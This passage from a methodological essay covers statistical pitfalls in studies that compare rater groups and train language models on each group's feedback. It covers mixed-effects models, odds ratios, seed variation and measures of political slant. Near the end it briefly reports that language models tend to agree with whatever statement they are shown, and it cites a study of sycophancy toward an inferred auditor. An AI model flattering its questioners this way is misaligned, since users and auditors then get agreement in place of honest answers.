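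A researcher can test whether the gap is real by fitting the model with and without β₁ and comparing how probable each version makes the observed ratings. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) explain this likelihood ratio test for comparisons of machine-learning systems in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*. They also calculate an intraclass correlation from the fitted variances. They want it to be high because they are interested in differences between test sentences, and a large share of variance between sentences means the measurement is reliable. In a comparison of rater groups, however, a large share between raters means there are fewer independent observations.

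### Letting the gap vary by item

The model above assumes that conservatives differ from liberals by the same amount on every item, which is unlikely. Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters who judged it, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Yet across all conversations, the study found no clear difference between these groups.

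A random slope allows for such variation:

score_ij = β₀ + (β₁ + w_i) × group_j + u_j + v_i + e_ij

The new term, w_i, is the gap on item i minus the average gap β₁. In lme4 the researcher replaces (1 | item) with (1 + group | item).

Without the slope, a study with many raters and few items can look far more conclusive than it is. Suppose the average gap in a study of 20 items is three points on a 100-point scale, and the gaps on individual items have a standard deviation of 10 points. The choice of items then contributes a standard error of 10/√20, or about 2.2 points, to the average gap, however many people take part. With thousands of raters, an analysis without the slope would give a narrow interval around three points. With the slope, the 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 7.4. With 1,761 items, the same variation would contribute a standard error of only 0.24 points.

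The researcher can leave the slope out if she only wants to describe those 20 items. But researchers who study training usually want a broader conclusion, since people will ask the trained model about things no rater saw. She can also try to explain the variation. Hagmann and colleagues add terms that let a difference between systems depend on a property of the text, such as its readability. A rater study could let the gap depend on topic in the same way.

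### Ordinal ratings and odds ratios

A linear model treats the step from "disagree" to "neutral" as equal to the step from "neutral" to "agree". That may be tolerable for PRISM's 100-point slider, but it is doubtful for a scale with three or five options. A cumulative link model avoids the assumption by estimating where each option begins. For each boundary c between two neighbouring options,

log[P(rating above c) / P(rating at or below c)] = −θ_c + β₁ × group_j + u_j + v_i

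The thresholds θ_c can lie at any distance from each other. The random intercepts work as before, and the researcher can again add a random slope.

The fraction on the left is the odds of a rating above the boundary, so exponentiating β₁ gives an odds ratio. Ali and colleagues fitted such a model and found an odds ratio of 0.821 for men compared with women on toxicity. This means that a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating are 18% lower than a woman's, not that men rate responses "18% less toxic", as they report. The difference between men and women in the percentage who agree that a response is toxic depends on the percentage of women who agree.

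| Women who agree that the response is toxic | Men who agree, at an odds ratio of 0.821 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 45.1% |
| 80% | 76.7% |

The effect on average scores is smaller than 18% too. Suppose 40% of women disagree that a response is toxic, 20% are neutral and 40% agree. Scoring these options 1, 2 and 3 gives an average of 2.00. With an odds ratio of 0.821, the men's average would be 1.91, about 5% lower.

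The same correction applies to politics. The 27% figure for conservatives' higher ratings of emotional awareness comes from an odds ratio of 1.271. If half of liberals agreed that a response was emotionally aware, 56% of conservatives would. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for emotional awareness, but the regression tables give that figure for sensitivity, a separate quality.) For Black raters compared with White raters, the odds ratio is 1.436, so 50% agreement among White raters would correspond to 59% among Black raters.

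Even these conversions slightly overstate the gap between whole groups. In a model with a rater intercept, the odds ratio compares a man and a woman who have the same personal leniency. Averaging over people whose leniency varies widely usually brings the two groups' percentages closer together.

The model also assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every boundary. If men are less likely than women to choose either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", a single odds ratio will hide this. Ali and colleagues merged their five options into three before fitting the regression, to make it more stable. This removes any difference between "agree" and "strongly agree", although they kept all five options when training models on each group's ratings.

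People also don't necessarily treat a middle option as lying between the other two. Homan and colleagues coded "safe" as 0, "unsure" as 1 and "unsafe" as 2. In *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, Gantt, Kane and White (2020) studied a different three-way judgement: whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Raters differed in how readily they chose the middle option, and they didn't use it as a midpoint. Gantt and colleagues concluded that such scales are better treated as three unordered categories. If "unsure" works the same way in safety ratings, a group that often chooses it is being cautious about answering rather than expressing moderate concern.

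### Cluster-robust errors and the bootstrap

A researcher can also keep an ordinary regression and correct only its standard errors. Cluster-robust errors do this by checking whether ratings from the same person tend to fall on the same side of the average. For a simple average of n ratings s₁, s₂ and so on, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

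where s̄ is the overall average and the sum covers every ordered pair of different ratings in the same cluster. A harsh rater's scores all lie below the average, so their products are positive and the error grows. If a person's ratings are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the error stays as it was.

Miller developed the formula for test questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. On one reading test, DROP, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, a design effect of about nine. On another, it was only 1.10 times as large. How much correction is needed therefore depends on the data, and a researcher can't assume it will be small.

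Kirk and colleagues clustered errors by participant when they tested who raises which topics. This is the right level for comparing groups, because group membership belongs to the person, not the individual rating. However, clustering by participant alone doesn't account for several people judging the same item, which requires clustering by item as well.

The method makes no assumption about how one person's ratings relate to each other, whereas a random intercept implies that every pair of them is equally correlated. Mandujano Reyes shows that the two approaches agree when this assumption holds, and suggests treating a disagreement between them as a warning that it doesn't. The assumption probably fails in PRISM, since two ratings from the same conversation are likely to be more alike than two from different conversations. A mixed-effects model could account for this by adding an intercept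 for each conversation.

A bootstrap estimates the error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. To compare groups, the researcher draws raters at random with replacement, keeps all of each rater's ratings, and recalculates the gap between the groups. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the gaps shows how much the result depends on which raters took part. A multilevel bootstrap also redraws the items, so the spread reflects the choice of both raters and items.

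### The trouble with few clusters

All these methods need enough clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 for cluster-robust standard errors and reports that, with 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate produces false positives 8% to 12% of the time. A rater study may have far more than 50 people in total but too few in the group of interest. Ali and colleagues' 1,095 participants include 28 Hispanic and 23 Middle Eastern or North African raters. Bootstrapping doesn't solve this problem, because it only resamples the same 23 people.

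Mixed-effects models also have trouble with few clusters, because they must estimate how much the clusters vary. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows this with simulated scores from three language models. The estimated variance between the models was 0.077, but its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. The five instructions in Ali and colleagues' regression provide little more information for estimating variance. Treating three countries as a random effect in a study of raters would reveal equally little about how much countries vary.

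Software sometimes estimates a random-effect variance as exactly zero. Mandujano Reyes encountered this with weakly clustered simulated data. The mixed-effects model silently became an ordinary regression, although the data were still clustered. A researcher who reported only that she had "used a mixed-effects model" would lead readers to believe, wrongly, that the model had accounted for the clustering.

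When there are few clusters, Lin recommends bias-corrected methods or checks with alternative analyses, and asks researchers to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation. Another option is a Bayesian model such as Homan and colleagues', which gives a range of plausible values for each variance and so shows the uncertainty even when the estimate is near zero. With few clusters, however, that range depends heavily on the researcher's prior assumptions.

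### More items or more ratings per item

Most datasets have only three to five ratings per item, and many don't record which ratings came from the same person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used three datasets with persistent rater identifiers to find out how much this matters:

- DICES-350, from the same project as Homan and colleagues' data, with 350 conversations that all 123 raters judged for safety
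- a toxicity dataset of 107,620 comments and 17,280 raters, in which the same people rated batches of 20 comments
- D3code, with 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries judged for offensiveness

They simulated a comparison between two language models. Model A's judgements were resampled from the human ratings. Model B's came from the same source, but with a fraction changed at random, so a good test should find that A is closer to the human ratings. The team varied the number of items, N, and the number of ratings per item, K, and ran each simulation 1,000 times.

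They drew the ratings in three ways. In the first, they used the same set of raters for every item, which preserves each person's habits. In the second, they drew new raters for each item, which breaks the link between one person's ratings. For the toxicity data, they also drew whole batches of items together with the people who had rated them. With D3code, they could use only the second method.

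Ignoring which ratings came from the same rater made the p-values too small. With 5,000 ratings from DICES and 30% of B's judgements changed, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when raters were drawn afresh and 0.045 when they were tracked. The effect was larger when the models were harder to tell apart. The table shows the smallest number of DICES ratings that gave a p-value below 0.05 with 20% of B's judgements changed.

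| Measure of agreement with human ratings | Raters drawn afresh for each item | Same raters for every item |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25,000 | not reached with 50,000 |
| F1 score | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Accuracy and the F1 score use only the most common label for each item. Mean absolute error compares the full spread of labels, which may be why it needs fewer ratings here. In the toxicity data with 30% changed, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed when using accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

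The best way to divide a fixed number of ratings also depended on the measure. For mean absolute error in DICES with 30% changed, 1,000 ratings gave the lowest p-value when divided into 25 conversations with 40 ratings each if the team drew raters afresh, and into 10 conversations with 100 ratings each if they kept track of raters. For accuracy in the toxicity data, one rating per comment worked best under both sampling methods. Pandita and colleagues advise dataset creators to consider more raters per item. Their results support this advice for measures that use the full spread of labels, but not for every measure.

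The small pools of raters limit these findings. Drawing 100 raters with replacement from 123 yields only about 69 different people on average. The toxicity comments have about five ratings each, so a simulation with 20 ratings per comment mostly repeats the same ones. When the team cut DICES to five raters, the p-values began to resemble those from the toxicity data, which suggests that the modest requirements for the toxicity data come partly from its small pool of raters.

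Pandita and colleagues leave demographic groups to future work, and their advice doesn't directly apply to comparing them. A comparison of groups depends mostly on the total number of people, so a hundred raters per item would help little if the same hundred people rated everything. If the intraclass correlation is 0.3, 5,000 ratings from 1,000 people are equivalent to about 2,270 independent ratings, while 5,000 from 100 people are equivalent to about 320.

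### How many random effects to include

Statisticians and psycholinguists disagree about how complex a mixed-effects model should be. Barr, Levy and colleagues argued in 2013 that researchers testing a hypothesis should "keep it maximal", including every random slope that the design allows. Their simulations showed that models with only random intercepts can produce far too many false positives when the effect varies between people or items. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues replied in 2015 that many datasets can't support such complex models, so the software may fail to find a solution or may estimate some variances as zero. They recommended removing terms that the data don't support. A maximal model can also miss real effects if its random slopes hardly vary.

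The design of a rater study determines which random slopes a model can include. The model can let the gap between groups vary by item if members of both groups rated the same items, as in Homan and colleagues' data, but not if each item has only one rater, as in PRISM. It can't let the liberal–conservative gap vary by rater, because each rater belongs to only one group.

Gantt and colleagues provide some evidence for simpler models. They trained a language model to predict individual raters' judgements, using 39,380 judgements from 507 people in one dataset and 79,360 from 1,108 in another. One version gave each rater an intercept, to account for differences in how people use the scale. Another also gave each rater slopes, to account for differences in how people interpret the sentences. A score of 0 meant the predictions were no better than always guessing the most common or average answer,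 and 1 meant they were as good as possible without knowing who the rater was.

With random intercepts, the scores on the two datasets were 1.15 and 1.53, and with random slopes they were 1.17 and 1.42. Slopes therefore gave no reliable improvement, and they made predictions worse for people who hadn't appeared in training. But these raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, and people may differ more deeply over what makes a good answer about abortion.

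A slope can also matter for a standard error even if it barely improves predictions. In the earlier example with 20 items, the gap between groups varied across items with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the groups are equally large and ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, this variation accounts for only 4% of the total variance. A researcher who judged the slope by how much it improved predictions might well drop it, and would then report a three-point gap as certain even though the data are compatible with no gap on new items.

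Rater slopes become important when the question concerns preferences rather than average scores. Suppose a researcher asks whether conservatives prefer language model A to language model B more strongly than liberals do. Comparing a rater's scores for the two models cancels out her leniency but not her personal liking for A, which affects every comparison she makes between them. The mixed-effects model needs a slope for each rater to capture this. Turning scores into preference pairs for DPO leaves the same problem, since it removes each rater's leniency but keeps her tastes. If one conservative who happens to like long answers contributes fifty pairs, they can't be treated as independent evidence that conservatives in general share that taste.

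## Training a model on each group's feedback: how many independent observations there are

Suppose the researcher with 1,000 raters trains one model on the left-wing raters' preference pairs and another on the right-wing raters' pairs. If she gives each model 5,000 test prompts, she gets 10,000 answers but still has only two models. With more prompts, she could measure more precisely how these two models differ, but she still couldn't determine whether politics caused the difference, because two models trained on the same group's feedback would also differ from each other.

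This is another case of pseudo-replication, in which the model corresponds to the plot and its answers to the plants. A group's feedback acts on a training run, which is one complete execution of training with its own random seed and data sample. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the preference pairs and the starting values of any newly added weights. A study of what a group's feedback does therefore has as many observations as it has independent training runs.

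### A worked example

Suppose the right-wing model scores 0.03 higher than the left-wing one on a scale from 0 to 1, and the choice of test prompts contributes a standard error of 0.005. The gap is six standard errors, which looks conclusive.

Now suppose that retraining on the same pairs with new seeds gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.02. The gap compares two runs, so both contribute to its error:

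SE = √(0.02² + 0.02² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.029

The gap is now about one standard error wide, and chance alone would often produce one as large. Unlimited test prompts would only reduce the error to 0.028. With R runs per group, the formula becomes

SE² = 2 × 0.02² / R + 0.005²

With five runs per group, the standard error falls to 0.0136 and the gap is 2.2 standard errors. That is still slightly too small to be significant at the 5% level, because the researcher has to estimate the variation between runs from only ten models, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.3.

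As with repeated ratings, she can compare five averages with five or give each run a random intercept.

### How much training runs vary

The 0.02 in the example is an assumption, and published measurements range widely around it. At the low end, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points over three seeds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO to improve how well a model describes its internal activations. Over five seeds, the improvement in score averaged 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

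Other models vary more between runs. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, includes two runs of KTO, a preference-training method, that started from the same checkpoint and used the same preference data. They scored 35.0% and 41.5% on one set of 200 questions, but their overall scores were closer, at 47.8% and 50.3%. Two runs of another method, SimPO, tied at 57.2% overall. A researcher who looks only at overall scores may therefore underestimate how much runs differ on a subset, such as questions about immigration.

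*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one training recipe with new seeds to measure how much results differ when only the seed changes. The runs varied about twice as much as the usual error bar, which reflects only the sampling of test questions.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on how much results vary between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.03, with the same prompt error as before, the researcher would need roughly 9 runs per group if the standard deviation between runs is 0.02, and 56 if it is 0.05. She can't know which applies until she has trained several models on the same data.

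Variation between runs matters less when the effect is very large. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of Democrats' and Republicans' most common answers to survey questions. Their agreement score is the share of a model's partisan answers that match one party, so 0.5 means the model leans toward neither party.

When Liu and colleagues changed the supervised fine-tuning data from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.00 to 0.99, a change too large for the random seed to explain. But they kept only questions that divide the parties, and every training example gave a party's majority answer. Real raters in the two parties agree about many responses and disagree within each party, so their feedback differs far less. The experiment shows that training can transmit a group's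 opinions when the contrast is extreme, but not how much ordinary ratings transmit.

### New seeds and new raters

Rerunning training with new seeds shows how much the result depends on chance in the training process. It doesn't show whether the result would hold for other members of the group, because every run uses the same people's ratings. If the conservatives in a sample happen to like long answers, models trained on their feedback may learn to write long answers with every seed, even if conservatives in general have no such preference.

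The formula needs another term for the variation between samples of raters. Suppose the trained model's score would vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 across fresh samples of raters from the same group, in addition to the 0.02 from the seed. The table shows how this affects the gap of 0.03.

| Samples of raters per group | Runs on each sample | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
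|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.031 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.029 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.019 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.014 | 2.2 |

Five runs on one sample take as much training as one run on each of five samples, but the second design is much more informative.

The extra samples have to consist of new people, though. Dividing 200 conservatives into five samples of 40 makes each sample less representative, and averaging the five models roughly restores the precision of the original 200. The division does provide an estimate of how much the result depends on who took part, which a single model per group can't.

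A researcher can also measure the gaps that arise when group membership has no effect. She pools all the raters, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, trains a model on each group's feedback and records the gap between the models. Repeating this 19 times shows how large a gap seeds and individual raters produce together. If the real gap is larger in absolute size than all 19 random ones, the chance of that happening without a group effect is one in 20. This takes 40 training runs, including two for the real groups, which is practical for small models but not for the largest ones. Orlikowski and colleagues used random groups in a similar way when they tested whether demographics help to predict ratings.

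### What Ali and colleagues trained

The study by Ali and colleagues, first released in November 2025, is the most direct test of whether raters' politics, sex or ethnicity changes a trained model. They recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and collected the ratings between September 2024 and January 2025. After they removed about a quarter of the recruits, for reasons such as failing attention checks or answering too fast, 1,095 remained.

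All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. A model without safety training wrote the responses, so that raters would see plenty of objectionable ones. The results may therefore not hold for ordinary requests.

After the ordinal regression on the ratings, the team used DPO to train separate models on the feedback of liberals and conservatives, White and Black raters, and women and men. They repeated each comparison with seven architectures of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85% of the time.

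| Comparison | Outcome | Raters in the smaller group | Gap between trained models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | 208 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | 138 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | 510 | −0.035 | 0.002 |

The first gap means that GPT-4o-mini classified about five more answers in every hundred as emotionally aware when the model that produced them was trained on liberals' feedback.

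Each group in a comparison contributed the same number of ratings, so no model was better trained because its group was larger. But Ali and colleagues don't report the size of these training sets in the paper or its supplement. At five responses per person, the Black raters supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness and the conservatives at most 1,040.

They don't report seeds either. The supplement mentions 17 fine-tuning runs per architecture and lists 17 conditions, which suggests one run per condition.

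### Seven architectures and one sample of raters

One run per condition would be a serious weakness in a study of a single architecture. Here the seven architectures partly make up for it, because each required new training runs. Ali and colleagues combined the seven gaps by random-effects meta-analysis, a method that medical researchers use to pool clinical trials. The weight of each architecture is

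weight = 1 / (σ² + τ²)

where σ² is the uncertainty within that architecture and τ² is the estimated variance of the true gap between architectures. If random seeds make the seven gaps scatter, τ² grows and the pooled interval widens.

The reported p-values imply standard errors of about 0.019, 0.014 and 0.011 for the three gaps. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.02, seeds alone would give the average gap over seven pairs of models a standard error of 0.011. The implied standard errors are large enough to include variation of that size, so seeds are not the most likely explanation for the findings.

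However, the p-values are probably too small. This type of meta-analysis treats τ² as known, although seven architectures provide only a rough estimate of it. With the same standard errors and a reference distribution suited to seven observations, the p-values would be about 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. The architectures also aren't fully independent, since at least three belong to the Llama 3 family.

A larger problem is that all seven liberal-trained models learned from the same liberals, and all seven conservative-trained models from the same conservatives. Adding an eighth architecture would reduce the error from training but not the error from sampling raters. If a new sample of raters would shift each group's models by a standard deviation of 0.02, as in the example above, the political gap would be 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.6.

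Nobody knows whether 0.02 is the right figure for this study, but raters within each group differed considerably. Krippendorff's alpha for their agreement about toxicity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, was 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. With so little agreement, a different sample of 208 conservatives could have produced noticeably different training data. Ali and colleagues could use their existing data to estimate the effect of who was sampled, by training on random halves of each group.

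The supplement also contains a useful check, though the team didn't design it for this purpose. They gave every trained model 1,000 general-knowledge questions, on which the raters' politics should make no difference. Across the seven architectures, the liberal-trained model's accuracy minus the conservative-trained model's ranged from −2.7 to 2.8 percentage points and averaged −0.1. Neither group's data therefore produced generally more capable models. This test would not detect a quirk of these particular raters that affected only emotional awareness.

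### Choosing the comparisons from the same ratings

Ali and colleagues chose which models to train after looking at the ratings. Their regression had shown that political and ethnic groups rated emotional awareness differently and that men and women rated toxicity differently, so they trained models for those comparisons.

The regression tables contain 14 coefficients for each of five qualities, or 70 tests. If the groups didn't differ, about 3.5 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and the team found seven. A strict correction for multiple testing divides the 5% threshold by 70, which gives about 0.0007. The rating differences behind the political comparison (p = 0.01) and the gender comparison (p = 0.002) don't meet that threshold, and the one behind the ethnic comparison (p = 0.001) is borderline.

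This matters because the same ratings then served as training data. If the conservatives in this sample judged emotional awareness differently by chance, their preference pairs may contain the same chance difference, and the trained models could reproduce it. A gap between the models would then partly repeat the first result, though it would look like confirmation from a second experiment. The problem may be milder than this suggests, because a group can give higher ratings without ranking the responses differently, and in the political comparison the difference in ratings and the difference between the trained models have opposite signs.

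Ali and colleagues could have tested this by also training models on groups whose ratings didn't differ in the regression, namely liberals and conservatives on toxicity, and men and women on emotional awareness. Gaps near zero would have made the chosen comparisons more convincing. If the gaps had also been around 0.04, the published ones might only reflect the difference between any two sets of people. They did score each trained model on the quality it hadn't been trained on, and found no significant gaps. That shows the effects were specific to the trained quality, but it is a different test, because the models weren't trained on the groups' ratings of the other quality.

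### Disagreement or the amount of data

The largest effects in the study come from a technical choice about how to handle disagreement over a response. The team trained models on toxicity ratings from all participants and varied only this choice. The table shows the change in toxicity relative to the untrained model. The numbers of labels are estimates from the rating counts.

| Treatment of disagreement | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
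|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 260 | −0.039 |

The first and last rows differ by 0.203, almost six times the gap between models trained on women's and men's feedback. Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting, and conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information.

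But the treatments also differ in how much data they leave. Raters disagreed about 85.3% of the responses, so keeping only the unanimous ones discards most of the data. According to the supplement, this treatment "results in fewer examples". Responses with few ratings are overrepresented among those that remain, because two raters are more likely to agree than four. Responses that are obviously toxic or obviously harmless are overrepresented too.

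The amount of data can't explain all the differences between treatments. Averaging, majority voting and taking one rater's rating all leave one label per response, yet their effects range from −0.146 to −0.229. Averaging also does nearly as well as keeping every rating, with a third of the labels. An average preserves some of the disagreement, since ratings of 1, 1 and 4 become 2, where a majority vote would give 1. That supports the team's interpretation for those treatments. For unanimous cases, the team didn't include the obvious control, a random selection of 260 responses with all their disagreements intact.

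### A panel chosen by lottery

The amount of data complicates another prominent study of who gives the feedback. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) borrowed sortition, a method for choosing citizens' assemblies by lottery, subject to quotas that make the panel resemble the population. The team drew a panel of 145 people from PRISM's raters that approximately matched American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status.

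They used DPO to train four versions of Llama. The first was trained on feedback from the panel alone, the second on feedback from PRISM's own representative US sample, and the third on feedback from all raters. For the fourth, they also used all raters but weighted each person by the probability that the lottery would select them. They repeated this with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

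The researchers compared the models using 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times per question, for 15,000 rankings in total. The rankings also included answers from the untrained base model. The best answer in each ranking earned four points and the worst earned none.

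| 8-billion-parameter model trained on | Raters | Preference pairs | Average passes through the data | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |

The panel-trained model beat the unweighted one in 61.8% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 60.2% to 63.4%. The interval is narrow because it reflects only the variation between questions. It would be just as narrow even if using another panel or seed reversed the result. Sana and colleagues sampled one panel and report no repeated runs.

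The four trained versions ranked in the same order at all three model sizes. If seeds alone determined that order, the chance of such agreement would be 1 in 576, so variation between runs is a poor explanation here as well. But if all three sizes learned from the same 145 people, the agreement is little evidence about other panels. The order could also reflect the size of the dataset rather than the panel's make-up, since the scores in the table rise as the number of pairs falls.

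Sana and colleagues gave every model 3,538 training steps, which is two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the panel's pairs. The weights changed more in the models trained on less data, by 0.275% for the panel and 0.291% for the US sample, against 0.240% for all raters. The team therefore retrained those two models with fewer steps until the changes matched. The order stayed the same, and the panel's lead over the US sample shrank from 0.341 to 0.315 points. This makes the size of the update an unlikely explanation for the differences between models. Repetition remains a possible explanation, because the retrained panel model was still trained on each pair about 12 times.

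The team's own mathematics suggests that demographics explain only a small part of the panel's advantage. Let L_i be the average training loss on rater i's pairs and π_i the probability that the lottery selects that rater. Averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, the loss is

(1/145) × Σ π_i L_i

The weighted model targets the same demographic balance as the panel, with ten times as much data. If balance were the main reason for the panel's success, the weighted model should have done about as well. But it finished 0.45 points behind the panel and only 0.08 ahead of the unweighted model, so most of the panel's lead must come from something else, such as the particular people drawn or the repetition of a small dataset.

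Comparing the weighted and unweighted models is the better test of representativeness, because both used the same pairs. The weighted model won 52.0% of the time. But the weighting also gives people with many ratings no more influence than people with few, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of representativeness.

Another control would be a panel of 145 people chosen at random without quotas. Comparing several such panels with several lottery panels would show whether quotas help and how much the choice of people matters. The "representative" panel matched American demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

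### Models for different countries

Two researchers also used PRISM in a small informal experiment to test whether national opinions carry over into a model. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model separately on preference pairs from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using about 600 pairs per country, all from conversations without a set theme. They then compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of each country's population. No model matched its own country reliably better than the others. With so little data and one model per country, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

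One comparison also shows the problem with counting questions as observations. The British-trained model matched Chilean opinion better than the Chilean-trained model did, by 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test across questions gave p < 0.001. That may well be a real difference between those two models, but it doesn't justify inferring that British feedback teaches Chilean opinions.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design, although it trained reward models rather than language models. The researchers chose seven countries with more than 20 raters each, leaving out the United States and the United Kingdom. They trained every setting three times, with the data in a different order each time, and tested each reward model on people from the same country whose ratings were not used in training. The results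 therefore concern other members of the group, unlike the results for any of the group-trained language models above.

With a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, training on a country's ratings raised the average accuracy in predicting held-out raters' choices from 58.6% to 62.1%. With the larger Tülu 3 reward model, accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 62.9%. The error bars over the three runs were mostly about one percentage point or less for this basic method, but one variant had an error bar of 6.6 points for Mexico.

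These error bars show how much results vary with the order of the data, but not with the choice of raters. Oh and colleagues held back 15% of each country's raters for testing, which is about three people in a country that barely met the threshold. All three runs appear to use the same split of raters, so a few unusual individuals could affect every run.

The team included a control for data size, which the other studies lack. Their method keeps mainly the pairs on which a country's raters disagree with the original reward model. To separate the effect of this selection from the effect of having less data, they also trained on random selections of the same size. Average accuracy was 63.7% with their selection and 60.3% with the random ones. They chose the best of nine cutoffs using the same test data, which somewhat inflates the method's accuracy, but the cutoffs on either side of it also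 gave higher accuracy than the random selections.

None of this establishes an effect of country. Any PRISM data might improve a reward model's predictions for PRISM raters by teaching it about the kinds of prompts and short answers in that dataset. To isolate nationality, Oh and colleagues would need to train a model on the same number of pairs from Canadian raters and test whether it predicts Mexican raters' choices less well than a model trained on Mexican feedback.

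## Measuring political slant: how the instrument changes the answer

After training a model on each group's feedback, a researcher needs to measure how far left or right each model leans. Researchers use at least six kinds of instrument for this, which often give different results for the same model.

| Instrument | What the researcher supplies | What she gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice questionnaire | Statements with fixed answers, such as "agree" and "disagree" | A position on a left–right scale |
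| Similarity to survey answers | Survey questions, and the answers that groups of people gave to them | A closeness score for each group |
| Reward scores on paired statements | A left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same issue | The difference between the reward model's two scores |
| Perceived slant | Models' responses, shown to people | The direction in which people think the responses lean |
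| Open-ended text | Ordinary requests, and a person or program to classify the responses | The shares of left-wing, right-wing and neutral responses |
| Probe | Text for the model to process, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations | A score for how closely the activations resemble those for, say, Republican text |

Fulay and colleagues used paired statements in 2024 to measure political slant in a reward model. Most of the other instruments measure it in a language model, so two results can differ simply because they describe different stages of the alignment process.

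### Questionnaires with fixed answers

The Political Compass Test is a popular website with 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It returns an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

A model can get a political score on this test without responding to the politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 statements for which agreement is right-wing and only 20 for which it is left-wing. A model that agreed with every statement would score about 0.26 points right of centre on their scale from −2 to 2. Language models do tend somewhat to agree with whatever statement they are given, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs its multiple-choice test with open-ended text for this reason.

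Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the site's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They calculated that a model choosing "strongly disagree" every time would score 4.36 on the authoritarian side. This is hard to reconcile with the other count, because if agreement is usually right-wing, constant disagreement should score as libertarian. One team may have reversed a sign.

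A score near zero is also ambiguous. Debevc and colleagues gave the test to eight models in 300 variations of language, wording and answer format. They also reversed the order of the options and of their labels, so a model that always picked the first option, or always picked "A", would average zero. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, scored near the centre, and only half of its answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, as would happen if it ignored the statements. For the largest Gemma model, the share was about 70%. If a researcher trained two very small models, each on a different group's feedback, both could score near the centre because neither can answer the questionnaire. The models in the informal country experiment had half a billion parameters, fewer than Gemma 3 1B.

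The choice of questionnaire matters as well. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, gave 11 models statements from the Political Compass and from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They scored the answers as follows:

bias towards a side = share of that side's statements the model agrees with − share it disagrees with

total bias = (right bias − left bias) / 2

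The total runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its left bias is 0.4. If it also agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its right bias is −0.2 and its total is −0.3. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, which solves the problem of unbalanced statements. But a model that stays neutral on everything also scores zero, though it would behave very differently.

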